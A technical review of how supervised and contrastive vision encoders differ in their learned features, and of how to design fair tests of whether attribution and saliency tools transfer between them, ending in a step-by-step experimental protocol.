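A contrastive encoder can learn features of several objects in one picture without some suppressing others. Chen, Luo and Li trained SimCLR and supervised ResNet-18 networks on canvases with up to 16 digits of equal size, using the same random crops for both, and tested linear probes on single digits. With eight digits that didn't overlap, SimCLR reached 99.2% and the supervised network 99.3%. With 16, SimCLR reached 98.3%, while the supervised network fell to 92.4%. Suppression became a problem when one digit was larger than the other, with the larger one dominating.

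Supervised networks also suppress features. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021) points out that contrastive learning has an additional source of bias, the choice of positives and negatives. It shows that minimising InfoNCE is not enough in general to prevent suppression, but that changing the pairs changes which features the encoder learns. Temperature also affects which features it learns, as *Learning the Unlearned* (2024) notes in its review of earlier work. That paper proposes training in stages, so that each stage learns features the previous ones missed.

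### Comparing two layers with CKA

To find out how far two networks differ overall, we need to compare layers whose units don't correspond. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) does this through the similarities between images. Run $m$ images through both networks and put the activations in matrices $X$ and $Y$, with one row per image. Subtract the mean of each column, then compute $K=XX^{\top}$ and $L=YY^{\top}$. Each is an $m$ by $m$ table of inner products between images, and

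$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}L_{ij}^2}} .$$

This is the cosine similarity of the two tables. It is 1 if both networks arrange the images the same way, apart from rotation and overall scale.

The table compares Network A with four other networks on four photographs: a dog on grass, a dog on sand, a cat on grass and a cat on sand. Network A has a single feature, for the animal, with the values $(1,1,-1,-1)$ on the photographs in that order. A feature for the background has the values $(1,-1,1,-1)$.

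| Features of the other network | CKA with network A |
|---|---:|
| Animal | 1.00 |
| Animal and background | 0.71 |
| Animal, and background three times as large | 0.11 |
| Background | 0.00 |

A linear probe could tell dogs from cats perfectly in the first three. CKA can therefore be low even when this information is present, because the second network may have another, larger feature.

### Similar middle layers, different last layers

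*Do Self-Supervised and Supervised Methods Learn Similar Visual Representations?* (Grigg, Busbridge and colleagues, 2021) used CKA to compare ResNet-50 networks trained on CIFAR-10, three with SimCLR and three with supervised learning. The two methods produced similar representations up to the intermediate layers, but the representations diverged rapidly in the last group of blocks.

Each block in a ResNet adds a correction to a running total. Grigg and colleagues found that the totals were similar in contrastive and supervised networks, but the corrections differed beyond the earliest layers. They conclude that the networks reach similar representations by different means. But part of the similarity may carry over from earlier blocks. If the total is $(10,0)$ and one network adds $(1,0)$ while the other adds $(0,1)$, the corrections are perpendicular but the new totals have a cosine similarity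 of 0.995. A tool that labels units may therefore give similar results for the two networks when applied to the totals, but very different results when applied inside a block.

To study the last layers, the researchers made two augmented versions of the test set and compared their representations at each layer. In SimCLR, the representations became more similar with depth, particularly in the last few layers. In the supervised network, they became less similar until the final group of blocks, where the similarity rose slightly. The researchers tested each network with its own training augmentations. The supervised network's were weaker, which made its test easier, but it still showed less invariance.

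In both networks, representations became more similar to the class labels with depth, and linear probes became steadily more accurate. The similarity rose much faster in the final layers of the supervised network. SimCLR therefore learned a good deal about classes by learning to ignore its augmentations, but training on labels didn't teach the supervised network to ignore them. The labels may not account for the entire difference, because SimCLR trained for 1,300 epochs and the supervised network for only 300.

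Gwilliam and Shrivastava compared the final embeddings of ImageNet images before and after altering the images. The label-free encoders were more invariant than the supervised one to colour jitter and blurring, which were among their training augmentations. They were also somewhat more invariant to rotation and vertical flips, which were not. The two clustering methods, SwAV and DeepCluster-v2, were less invariant than the rest.

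An embedding can score a high CKA in this test and still encode colour. Suppose it has the animal feature above and a colour feature a tenth as large. Even if jitter scrambled the colour values completely, CKA would still be above 0.999. Yet a probe could recover the colour of an unaltered photograph. This is one way an encoder could look invariant to colour and still do well on flowers.

### Two networks joined in the middle

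Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, tested whether one network can use another's features. They cut two trained networks at the same depth and joined the lower layers of one to the upper layers of the other through a small new layer, the only part they trained. In a ResNet, this layer linearly mixes the channels at each position. The stitching penalty is the increase in error over the intact network that supplied the upper layers.

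A stitching layer could join supervised and self-supervised ImageNet networks of the same architecture with an accuracy penalty of at most 5%, although their CKA, a measure of representational similarity, ranged from 0.35 to 0.9. CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in their random starting weights had penalties of up to 3%, though CKA was as low as zero for some of them. Lower layers with random weights gave a high penalty, so the stitching layer is too simple to learn the task by itself.

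Both results can be right, as the four photographs show. Suppose the upper layers come from network A, which uses only the animal feature, and the lower layers come from the network with the oversized background feature. The two networks have a CKA of only 0.11, but the stitching penalty is zero because the stitching layer can give the background a weight of zero and pass on the animal feature. In the other direction, the lower layers come from network A, which has no background feature, so the penalty will be high if the upper layers need one.

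Two networks can have a low stitching penalty even if one keeps information about rotation and the other drops it, because the stitching layer learns from class labels and the penalty counts only classification errors. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that stitching depends on the chosen task, but accept this because it lets the method ignore irrelevant features.

*Measuring the Measures* (2025) compares other similarity measures across 35 vision models. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) correlates the distances between images, much as CKA compares inner products. Soft matching pairs individual units in the two networks. Linear predictivity measures how well a linear map can predict one network's activations from the other's. Each tool in the preceding sections depends on a different kind of similarity, so no single measure can predict how well all of them transfer.

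| Tool | What the networks need to share | Closest measure |
|---|---|---|
| Unit labels | single units | soft matching |
| Probes and concept vectors | information that a linear map can extract | linear predictivity, stitching |
| Similarity maps, nearest neighbours and sparse autoencoders | large features and distances between images | CKA, RSA |

### Are label-free encoders alike?

Gwilliam and Shrivastava also compared the label-free encoders with one another and found that the early and middle layers were fairly similar, but the final embeddings differed substantially. DeepCluster-v2 was closer to the supervised network than MoCo was to Barlow Twins. The researchers conclude that no single method, such as SimCLR or MoCo, can represent the whole field.

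Garrido and colleagues found almost the opposite. In their experiments, CKA was about as high between encoders trained with different methods as between encoders trained with the same method. They suggest that the earlier differences came from projection heads and augmentations, which varied between the networks. Their set-up also differed from the earlier work in several ways.

| | Gwilliam and Shrivastava | Garrido and colleagues |
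|---|---|---|
| Methods | SimCLR, MoCo v2, SwAV, DeepCluster-v2, Barlow Twins, SimSiam | SimCLR, VICReg and two hybrids of them |
| Source of networks | mostly published checkpoints | trained for the study |
| Training length | 100 to 1,000 epochs | 100 epochs |
| Augmentations | each method's own | the same for all |

Gwilliam and Shrivastava's experiments support part of this explanation. SwAV trained with its full batch size and usual crops resembled DeepCluster-v2 with the same settings more than it resembled SwAV with a small batch. Training length, however, mattered little. SimCLR networks trained for 100 to 1,000 epochs resembled one another more than they resembled networks trained with any other method, although their probe accuracies differed by several points. The difference in accuracy between two encoders is therefore a poor guide to how similar their features are.

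However, Garrido and colleagues chose methods that were already closely related. VICReg, like Barlow Twins, penalises correlations between coordinates, and the two hybrids change its loss step by step into something like SimCLR's. The comparison didn't include MoCo or any clustering method. It shows that contrastive and non-contrastive losses can lead to nearly the same features under one recipe, but not that SwAV or SimSiam would learn those features too. Nobody has established whether they would by repeating Gwilliam and Shrivastava's comparison with only the heads and augmentations changed. Until someone does, a result for one published SimCLR checkpoint can only be attributed to its whole training recipe.

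### Newer comparisons of many models

Large collections of models allow broader comparisons, but the models usually differ in many ways at once. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) uses 35 encoders, including supervised and self-supervised versions of both convolutional networks and transformers. All were pre-trained on ImageNet-1k, so differences in training data can't explain why the groups differ.

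Mahaut and Baroni (2026), in *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*, followed images through the layers of four large networks. Two were classifiers, a vision transformer and a convolutional network called ConvNeXt. The others were DINOv2 and iGPT, which learns by predicting the next pixel. To compare two layers, the researchers found each image's nearest neighbour in layer $A$ and looked up its rank $r$ among the neighbours in layer $B$:

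$$\Delta(A\to B)\approx\frac{2}{N}\,\text{mean}(r).$$

With 10,000 images, an average rank of 500 gives a value of 0.1, while unrelated layers give about 1. The value depends on which layer is used to predict the other, so it can show that one layer contains more information than another. It was at most 0.4 when DINOv2's late layer predicted neighbours in the supervised transformer, and about 0.6 in the other direction.

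Some of the additional information was about simple visual properties. Mahaut and Baroni grouped photographs by amount of edges, warmth of colour and roughness of texture, then measured what share of each image's ten nearest neighbours belonged to the same group. The share expected by chance was 15.2%. In early layers, it was above 48% for all four networks. In late layers, it fell considerably in both classifiers but stayed high in DINOv2 and iGPT.

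This result doesn't necessarily contradict the theory, even though DINOv2 also trains on recoloured copies. Mild colour jitter leaves a lawn greenish, and the theory describes the output of the projection head, which comes after the layers tested here. DINOv2 is also nearly four times as large as the supervised transformer and learned from different images, so the comparison doesn't show whether labels caused the difference. The result does contradict the idea that encoders trained with augmentations always lose more low-level detail than classifiers do.

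In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) looked for features that recur across 162 models. For each model, they used the layer before the output to compute a table $S$ of similarities between 22,248 photographs of objects. They approximated $S$ as $WW^{\top}$, where $W$ has 50 columns and no negative entries. Each column is a dimension that assigns every photograph a weight. A dimension is universal if most other models have one with similar weights.

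Universal dimensions were much easier to understand than model-specific ones. People shown the photographs with the largest weights on each dimension found no common concept or appearance for 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal ones. Yet the model-specific dimensions contributed just as much to the similarities between images as the universal ones did. A tool that names features will therefore tend to find what models share, and may not explain much of what makes a particular encoder different.

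Mahner and colleagues conclude that neither architecture, training objective nor training data alone accounts for how universal a model's dimensions are. Objectives may still matter. Among ResNet-50 networks trained on different visual tasks, the type of task explained about 60% of the variance in universality. In another comparison, SimCLR, MoCo, Barlow Twins, SwAV and DeepCluster scored higher than older label-free methods. The difference was large but not statistically significant after correction ($p=0.065$), though with only ten networks the test could easily have missed a real effect. None of the controlled comparisons was between supervised and contrastive networks of the same architecture.

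### The choice of layer can decide the result

Many tools default to the last layers, where features learned with and without labels differ most. Grad-CAM and LaFAM use the last convolutional layer, the usual attention map comes from the last attention layer, and published detector counts for MoCo come from the last convolutional stage. If a tool gives worse results there on a contrastive encoder, it may be less faithful, or it may be accurately showing that the features are different. This default can also put supervised transformers at a disadvantage, since their attention maps outline objects better in earlier layers than in the last ones.

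A tool that works on the middle layers of a supervised classifier will probably work on those of a contrastive encoder too, because the two networks are similar there. Testing the middle layers is useful for studying edges or parts of objects, but the results may not hold for the final embedding, which search engines and probes normally use.

Layers with the same number may also be at different stages of processing. In Grigg and colleagues' experiment, SimCLR "stalled" at the start of each group of blocks, where its layers resembled earlier layers of the supervised network, and then caught up. A difference between the two networks' 30th layers could disappear if we instead compared SimCLR's 30th layer with the supervised network's 27th.

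Suppose a researcher trains concept vectors for "yellow" at every layer of a classifier and of SimCLR. The vectors from both networks might detect yellow flowers well in the middle layers, while only the classifier's still work in the last layer. This would suggest that the method works on both networks and that SimCLR's colour information becomes weaker or harder to read towards the end. Someone who tested only the last layer might conclude instead that concept vectors don't transfer to contrastive encoders.

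## How should a test of transfer be designed?

A fair test of transfer has to separate how faithful a tool's explanations are from differences in what the networks learned and in how strongly their outputs change when pixels are missing. Few published comparisons can do this. *Augmentations vs Algorithms* (2024) reports that even self-supervised methods have mostly not been compared directly with each other, because such comparisons take a lot of time and computation and the methods are hard to move between software frameworks.

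### Stating the claim

A testable claim about transfer specifies the tool, the target scalar, the layer and the use. "Grad-CAM works on SimCLR" leaves out the last three, so it is too vague to test. A testable claim would be "Integrated gradients, applied to the similarity between a photograph's final embedding and those of a set of related pictures, ranks patches about as faithfully on SimCLR as on a matched classifier, so engineers can use it to debug an image search engine."

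A test of transfer should explain the same scalar on both networks. If it explains a class score on the classifier and a similarity on the encoder, a difference in results could come from the choice of scalar rather than from the networks. Similarities can be computed on both. For a claim about classification, researchers can discard the classifier's original head and train new probes on both frozen encoders. The probes need the same loss, since changing it can move localisation scores by tens of points. The choice between a class score and its softmax probability also matters. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, found that almost every attribution method did worse on a ResNet-50 when it explained the probability.

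A test of transfer should examine the layer that the intended application uses. For image search, it should check whether the tool explains the final embeddings, especially since Grigg and colleagues found that SimCLR and supervised networks diverge mostly in their last layers. Researchers who test several layers should decide beforehand which one they will base their conclusion on.

### Matching the networks

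Architecture alone can change how well a tool works. Hesse and colleagues found that most attribution methods were more faithful on VGG-16 than on a ResNet-50, and less faithful on a vision transformer than on the ResNet-50. Faithfulness scores fell as ResNets got deeper and rose when the researchers removed batch normalisation.

A test of transfer should compare supervised and contrastive encoders with the same architecture, because the performance of attribution methods can vary with architecture. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 attribution methods on eight classifiers, including a ResNet-50 and several newer kinds of transformer. It ranked the methods on each network by how often the highest-scoring pixel fell inside a box around the object. The average correlation between two networks' rankings was 0.35, where 1 would mean identical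 rankings and 0 unrelated ones. Grad-CAM had one of the two best scores on the ResNet-50 (0.98) and the worst on the transformer EfficientViT-B2 (0.55). All eight networks learned from labels, so contrastive training can't explain these differences. Comparing a supervised ResNet with a DINO transformer would therefore mix the effects of architecture and training.

A test of transfer should also control for augmentations. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2020), in *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models*, tested contrastive ResNet-50 networks on twelve kinds of image distortion. Five methods, including MoCo, were about as fragile as supervised networks. SimCLR was much more robust to random noise, low contrast and the removal of coarse detail, although its training included none of these. The researchers could not tell whether this was due to the objective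 or the augmentations. Comparing SimCLR with a supervised network trained on the same augmentations would help to answer this. A follow-up from the same group, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), obtained such supervised baselines.

The following set of networks changes one thing at a time:

| Network | Labels | Loss | Augmentations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | yes | cross-entropy | standard |
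| Matched classifier | yes | cross-entropy | SimCLR's |
| Supervised contrastive | yes | contrastive | SimCLR's |
| SimCLR | no | contrastive | SimCLR's |

If a tool scores lower on the matched classifier than on the ordinary one, the augmentations are the likely cause. A drop from the matched classifier to the supervised contrastive network suggests that the form of the loss is responsible, and a drop from that network to SimCLR suggests that the missing labels are. It is also useful to run the tool on an untrained network with the same architecture, because this shows what the tool produces when the network has learned nothing.

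The same augmentations may not suit supervised and contrastive training equally well. *Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning through Background Augmentations* (2021) reports that changing the backgrounds of training images substantially improved self-supervised networks but did not help supervised ones. It suggests that supervised networks may need much longer training to benefit from strong augmentations. A classifier matched to the encoder's augmentations could therefore be weaker than an ordinary one, which is a reason to test both and report their accuracy.

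All the trained networks should also see the same images for the same number of epochs. Small differences in training length may matter less than differences in architecture. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) found that rankings of attribution methods varied greatly across architectures and datasets but were very consistent across checkpoints from one training run.

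### Why masking favours some networks

The most common tests of faithfulness are masking tests such as the deletion and insertion scores, which *Less is More* (2025) still uses. A good map has a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

Both scores also depend on how robust the network is to missing regions, and contrastive encoders may be more robust. Using objects cut out of video frames, Purushwalkam and Gupta (2020), in *Demystifying Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, measured how consistently a network's units stayed active for a kind of object as something else hid more of it. On a scale where 100 is perfect consistency, the ten best units for each kind of object averaged 80.9 in a supervised ResNet-50, 84.2 in MoCo v2 and 84.5 in PIRL, another contrastive method. They attribute the difference to random crops, which train a contrastive encoder to match part of an object with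 the whole.

The gap is modest and comes from one network of each kind, but even a small difference in robustness can distort a masking test. Suppose an image has four patches that contribute 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to the output. A fragile network's output is the sum of the visible contributions. A robust network's output is the square root of that sum, so it stays high for longer as patches are masked. Suppose also that a tool ranks the patches perfectly on both networks. The table gives the average output over the five steps from all patches visible to none, or from none to all.

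| Measure | Fragile network | Robust network |
|---|---:|---:|
| Deletion, correct order | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Deletion, random order | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Insertion, correct order | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Insertion, random order | 0.50 | 0.61 |

The tool works equally well on both networks, but it seems worse on the robust one when measured by deletion and better when measured by insertion. Subtracting the score for a random order removes most of this bias. The tool's advantage over a random order is 0.10 on the fragile network by both measures, and 0.08 by deletion and 0.07 by insertion on the robust one. Some bias remains because the robust network's output changes less overall.

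The result also depends on what replaces the hidden pixels. SimCLR trains on blurred images, so a blurred patch is closer to its training data than to an ordinary classifier's. A black patch may be unlike the training data of either model. A test should therefore use at least two kinds of replacement and check that the conclusion is the same.

Masking can even push a network towards a particular answer. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan that a transformer correctly classified as containing a tumour. When they hid irrelevant parts of the scan, the network's answer changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. Researchers measure this missingness bias by comparing how often the network predicts each class on masked images, $q_c$, and on intact ones, $p_c$:

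$$\text{bias}=\sum_c q_c\ln\frac{q_c}{p_c}.$$

If a classifier labels half of the intact scans but only 20% of the masked ones "tumour", the bias is $0.2\ln 0.4+0.8\ln 1.6$, or 0.19. It would be zero if masking didn't change how often the classifier gives each label. An encoder has no classes, but we could sort its embeddings of intact images into clusters and count how often masked images fall into each cluster. If the bias is much larger in one network than in the other, their masking scores are not comparable.

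Sridhar and colleagues correct the bias by training a linear layer on the frozen network's outputs, so that masked images produce the same output as intact ones. With a 2,048-number embedding, this layer would have about 4.2 million weights and could easily overfit. For large outputs, they recommend a simpler version that only rescales and shifts each number, which here needs 4,096 weights. Researchers have to apply the same version to both networks. The correction could hide real effects, because the layer is trained to keep the output the same even when the missing patch mattered.

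### Ranking patches instead of adding up outputs

Hesse and colleagues avoid much of this problem by comparing rankings instead of outputs. They divide an image into 16 patches and delete one at a time. The drop in the class score shows how much the network depends on that patch. They then sum the attribution map within each patch and compute the rank correlation between these sums and the drops. The correlation is 1 if the map ranks the patches in the same order as the drops and about 0 if its order is random. In the four-patch example, a perfect map scores 1 on both networks, because the robust network's drops are all smaller but in the same order.

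To make images with a missing patch familiar to the network, Hesse and colleagues first fine-tuned it for 30 epochs on ImageNet, with one random patch deleted from half of the images. This took about seven hours for a ResNet-50. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy slightly on intact images, from 76.1% to 76.9%, and raised it from 41.9% to 54.0% on images missing the patch whose deletion hurt accuracy most. Despite this gain in robustness, the network's outputs and Grad-CAM maps remained much closer to the original's than those of a different architecture were.

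For a contrastive encoder, the drop in similarity can replace the drop in the class score. If the encoder is fine-tuned on images with deleted patches, the contrastive loss directly rewards it for ignoring what is missing, whereas cross-entropy rewards a classifier for this only through the label. Researchers should fine-tune each network with its own loss and check that the ranking of the patches is similar before and after.

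This score can also understate an object's importance. If a photograph shows two similar dogs, deleting either one may change nothing, so both seem unimportant. High scores are rare. The best general-purpose method reached only 0.25 on the ResNet-50, although BagNet-33, a network built to be easy to explain, reached 0.80. A tool could therefore transfer perfectly and still be poor on both networks, so a test should also require a minimum score on the classifier.

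Rank and other correlations are uninformative if each masking step hides too few pixels. Nishankar and colleagues used a standard measure that hides 224 random pixels at a time, about 0.4% of the image, repeats this 20 times, and correlates the change in output with the total importance of the hidden pixels. The averages for all methods and networks lay between −0.07 and 0.09, and scores for single images had a standard deviation of 0.22 to 0.25. The correlation between two unrelated lists of 20 numbers has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{19}$, or 0.23, so these scores are close to chance. In a study of transfer that used this measure, every tool would seem to transfer because its scores would be near zero on both kinds of network.

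### When a map should miss the object

Localisation scores measure how well a map matches objects that people have marked. They need no masking, so an encoder's robustness to masking doesn't affect them, but they reward maps for highlighting the marked object. A faithful map can score poorly when the encoder relies on something else, such as the logo that Kauffmann and colleagues found behind CLIP's similarity score for two trucks.

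Suppose 60% of a similarity score comes from a dog and 40% from the sand around it. A faithful map places 60% of its importance on the dog. If maps are scored by how much importance they place on the dog, a map that ignores the sand gets 100% and scores higher than the faithful one. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) criticises the same practice in research on language models, where some papers prefer an explanation because it marks the words a person would have chosen.

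Localisation tests can also be too easy. In Nishankar and colleagues' benchmark, a random pixel fell inside the box around the object 61% of the time, because the boxes were large and usually central. Grad-CAM scored a perfect 1.00 on three transformers. The researchers then measured what share of each map's total importance lay within the object's exact outline. A random map would score 0.18 on this measure. Grad-CAM's scores on the same three networks fell to between 0.51 and 0.60, and no method scored higher than 0.60 on any network.

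Small differences in the box scores deserve little weight. The study used 1,000 photographs, but on three of the networks all eleven scores are an even number of hundredths, such as 0.86 and 0.92. We would expect only even hundredths from 50 photographs, but 1,000 would almost certainly give some odd ones.

Object outlines are more useful for finding out whether SimCLR's maps assign more importance to the background than a classifier's do. Masking parts of the image can then show whether the maps are right. The masks should be squares rather than object outlines because, as Hesse and colleagues point out, a dog-shaped hole still reveals that there was a dog.

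### Checking that a map depends on the weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced a test of whether a saliency map depends on what the network learned. Researchers replace the network's trained weights with random ones and redraw the map after each change. They can randomize all the layers at once, one after another until none is trained, or only one while the rest stay trained. If the map hardly changes, the tool is not explaining what the network learned.

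According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed this check despite good results on other measures. Guided gradients scored best in Sammani and colleagues' masking tests on SimCLRv2 and Barlow Twins. They may mostly highlight edges, which often matter to any vision network, so a high masking score alone is not enough to show that a tool transfers.

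Failing the check isn't always conclusive, because the result depends on the images, as *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows. If each photograph has a single prominent object, a good map of a trained network and a map of a random one may both highlight it. The paper therefore uses pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape. One network was trained to name the digit and another to name the shape. Ordinary and guided gradients both highlighted the object each network was trained to name, and gave visibly different maps for a random network.

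A second check from the original work trains a classifier on shuffled labels. SimCLR has no labels to shuffle, but we could permanently pair each photograph with another chosen at random and train the encoder to match copies of the two. It would have to memorise the pairs, much as a classifier has to memorise random labels. A tool that gives the same maps for this encoder and one trained normally is probably showing properties of the picture.

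### Planting a feature with a known role

We rarely know the correct explanation for photographs, but we can add a feature and control whether it is useful. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) did this with a translucent watermark and 9,600 pictures of cats and dogs. In the first version of the dataset, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark, so it helped identify dogs. In the second, half of the dogs and half of the cats had it, so it was useless. The third version had no watermarks. For each version, they trained convolutional networks with five random starts on each of five random splits of the data.

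The first group of networks did learn to use the watermark. Their AUC was 0.92 when the watermark still indicated a dog and 0.79 when it no longer did. The networks trained on the balanced version scored 0.89 in both cases, so the watermark hardly affected their performance.

The attribution maps barely showed this difference. Clark and colleagues divided the average importance of the pixels in the watermarked area by the average for the whole image. For all five attribution methods and all three groups of networks, this ratio was about 2 when a test picture had the watermark and about 1 when it didn't. Depending on the method and the networks compared, the presence of the watermark explained 42 to 72% of the variation in the ratio, and whether the watermark had been useful in training explained 2 to 3%. An edge filter, which doesn't use a network, gave similar results.

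This is a serious problem for tests of transfer. If maps mostly follow bright or sharp structures in the picture, they will look alike on a classifier and a contrastive encoder, and the tool will seem to transfer well. However, the experiment used only one type of convolutional classifier and default settings, and it didn't include masking methods such as RELAX. It also used the absolute value of each map, which hides whether the watermark counted for or against "dog". For the networks trained without watermarks, high importance may be partly correct, since adding watermarks to the test pictures lowered their AUC.

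To run the same experiment on a contrastive encoder, we need a logo that helps the encoder match copies of a photograph instead of predict a label, like the random numbers in the feature-suppression experiments. We could train one encoder with the same logo on all copies of a photograph, chosen from a large set of small logos, and another with a logo chosen at random for each copy. We would have to add the logos after cropping, or some copies would lose them. A faithful tool should give the logo much more importance on the first encoder than on the second. Before looking at any maps, we should check that changing the logo moves the first encoder's embedding much more than the second's.

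We can put a classifier through the same procedure, using logos that do or don't depend on the class. For each network, we then measure how well the map distinguishes useful logos from useless ones. Clark and colleagues warn that conspicuous planted features can make tools look better than they are, so the logos should be no brighter or sharper than the rest of the picture.

### Asking people to predict the network

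A faithful map may still be useless to people. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) proposes to measure usefulness by how well people learn to predict a network's output. One group studies examples with explanations, and another studies the same examples without them. Both groups then predict the output for new images. The tool's usefulness is the first group's accuracy divided by the second's, so a value above 1 means the explanations helped.

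Nobody sees explanations during the final test because an explanation can reveal the network's answer without teaching anything about the network, according to *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which presents the same framework. For example, if a picture shows a dog and a cat, a map that covers only the dog gives away that the network answered "dog". Measuring people's predictions also avoids judging maps by how much people like them.

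For an encoder, people could see three photographs and predict which of the last two has an embedding closer to the first one's. Guessing would be right half the time. The same question works for a classifier's embeddings, so the two results are comparable. A third group should study with an edge filter's output, because any highlighting might make people pay closer attention.

This kind of experiment is expensive, and it measures the combined effect of the tool and the display. It is necessary only if the claim is about helping people, so a study of whether maps are faithful can leave it out.

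### Gain over random maps

In an invented example, a tool scores 0.70 on a classifier and 0.55 on a contrastive encoder. Random maps, which use no information about the network, score 0.40 and 0.25. The tool beats them by 0.30 on both networks, so the 0.15 drop in its raw score, which could be mistaken for poor transfer, comes entirely from the drop in the random maps' score.

Subtraction is not the only way to account for random maps, and the others give different answers:

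| Comparison | Classifier | Encoder |
|---|---:|---:|
| Raw score | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Gain over random | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Gain as a share of the distance to 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Score divided by random score | 1.75 | 2.20 |

Measuring the share of the distance from a random map's score to 1 that the tool covers makes the tool look worse on the encoder, while the ratio of the tool's score to the random score makes it look better. The share is only sensible if a perfect map would score 1 on both networks, which is true of Hesse and colleagues' rank correlation but not of insertion or deletion. The ratio becomes unstable when random maps score close to zero. The gain, which is the tool's score minus the random score, is the safest default, but researchers have to choose it before they see the results so that they can't pick whichever comparison supports them.

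The random maps also have to resemble the tool's maps. Hiding one large region affects a network differently from hiding the same number of scattered pixels, so noise is a poor comparison for a smooth Grad-CAM map. A map the tool made for a different photograph is a better comparison. It has the same smoothness and tendency to highlight the centre, so any gain over it must come from information about the photograph being tested.

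### Why finding no difference is not enough

Suppose we train three classifiers and three encoders. The tool's average gain is 0.30 on the classifiers and 0.24 on the encoders, with a standard deviation of 0.04 within each group. The 95% confidence interval for the drop in gain from classifiers to encoders runs from −0.03 to 0.15. The interval includes zero, so an ordinary significance test finds no significant difference. But it also extends to 0.15, half of the tool's gain on the classifiers. We can't conclude that the tool transfers, because the experiment is too small to rule out a large drop.

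To show transfer, researchers first have to choose a margin, the largest loss they would accept given how the tool will be used. If the tool gains 0.30 over random maps on the classifiers and an edge filter gains 0.20, a loss of 0.10 would reduce the tool's gain to the filter's. A margin of 0.05 would preserve at least half of the tool's advantage over the filter. Researchers then compute a 90% confidence interval for the loss. If its upper end is below the margin, the tool transfers by this standard. When the true loss equals the margin, the chance of wrongly concluding that the tool transfers is at most 5%.

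The number of training runs largely determines whether this is possible. The table assumes a standard deviation of 0.04 between runs, as above.

| Training runs of each kind | Half-width of the 90% interval | Largest observed loss that passes a margin of 0.05 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 0.070 | none, even at zero loss |
| 5 | 0.047 | 0.003 |
| 10 | 0.031 | 0.019 |

A claim about SimCLR in general needs several SimCLR encoders, each trained from scratch, no matter how many images are tested. With 1,000 images and one network of each kind, the uncertainty from the choice of images may be only about 0.02, but retraining the networks from a new random start could change the result by more. Checkpoints from one run are too similar to count separately, and so are repeated fine-tuning runs from one set of pre-trained weights. Hesse and colleagues' scores were extremely stable across random seeds, but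 each fine-tuning run began with the same pre-trained weights.

Nishankar and colleagues follow this principle by treating their eight networks, not their images, as the independent cases. One of their faithfulness measures narrowly failed to separate the attribution methods after correction for multiple tests ($p=0.055$), and they rightly call this result inconclusive. For the measure that hides 224 pixels at a time, they take a $p$-value of 0.57 as evidence that the methods don't differ. But a high $p$-value can't show this, because the measure may have been too noisy to detect a difference.

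### A protocol for a small group

*Analysis of Spatial augmentation in Self-supervised models* (2024) trained encoders at a manageable scale, with 400 epochs on CIFAR-10 and similar datasets and 200 epochs on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The protocol below tests one attribution method on ResNet-18 networks, using ImageNet-100.

1. Write down the tool, target scalar, layer and use. Choose one main measure, a minimum score for the classifier and a margin. A pilot with three ordinary classifiers can show how much the tool gains over random maps and an edge filter, and roughly how much the gain varies between runs.
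2. Train ten SimCLR encoders and ten matched classifiers for 200 epochs, each from a new random start. Train three supervised contrastive networks and use the three pilot classifiers to investigate the cause of any difference. This takes 26 training runs in total.
3. If the claim is about classification, freeze all the encoders and train identical linear probes on them with binary cross-entropy.
4. Randomise the weights of one network of each kind, layer by layer. If the maps hardly change, repeat the check with pictures of two objects, and stop if the tool fails again.
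5. Fine-tune a copy of every network on images with one of 16 patches deleted, using its original loss. ImageNet-100 has about a tenth of ImageNet's photographs, so this should take less than an hour per network if Hesse and colleagues' seven hours scale with the number of images.
6. On 1,000 new photographs, compute the rank correlation between the map and the effect of deleting each patch. Do the same with maps from other photographs and with an edge filter. Repeat the fine-tuning and the test with a second kind of replacement for the deleted patches.
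7. Average the gain over all the photographs to get one number for each network. Compute the loss in gain from the matched classifiers to SimCLR and its 90% confidence interval, using the networks as the independent cases.
8. Conclude that the tool transfers if the whole interval is below the margin, and that it doesn't if the whole interval is above it. If the margin lies inside the interval, report that the result is undecided and train more networks.
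9. Train a few small networks on CIFAR-10 with useful and useless logos, and check that the tool can tell them apart on both kinds of network. If it can't, its maps may follow conspicuous parts of the picture, and a positive result in step 8 would mean little.
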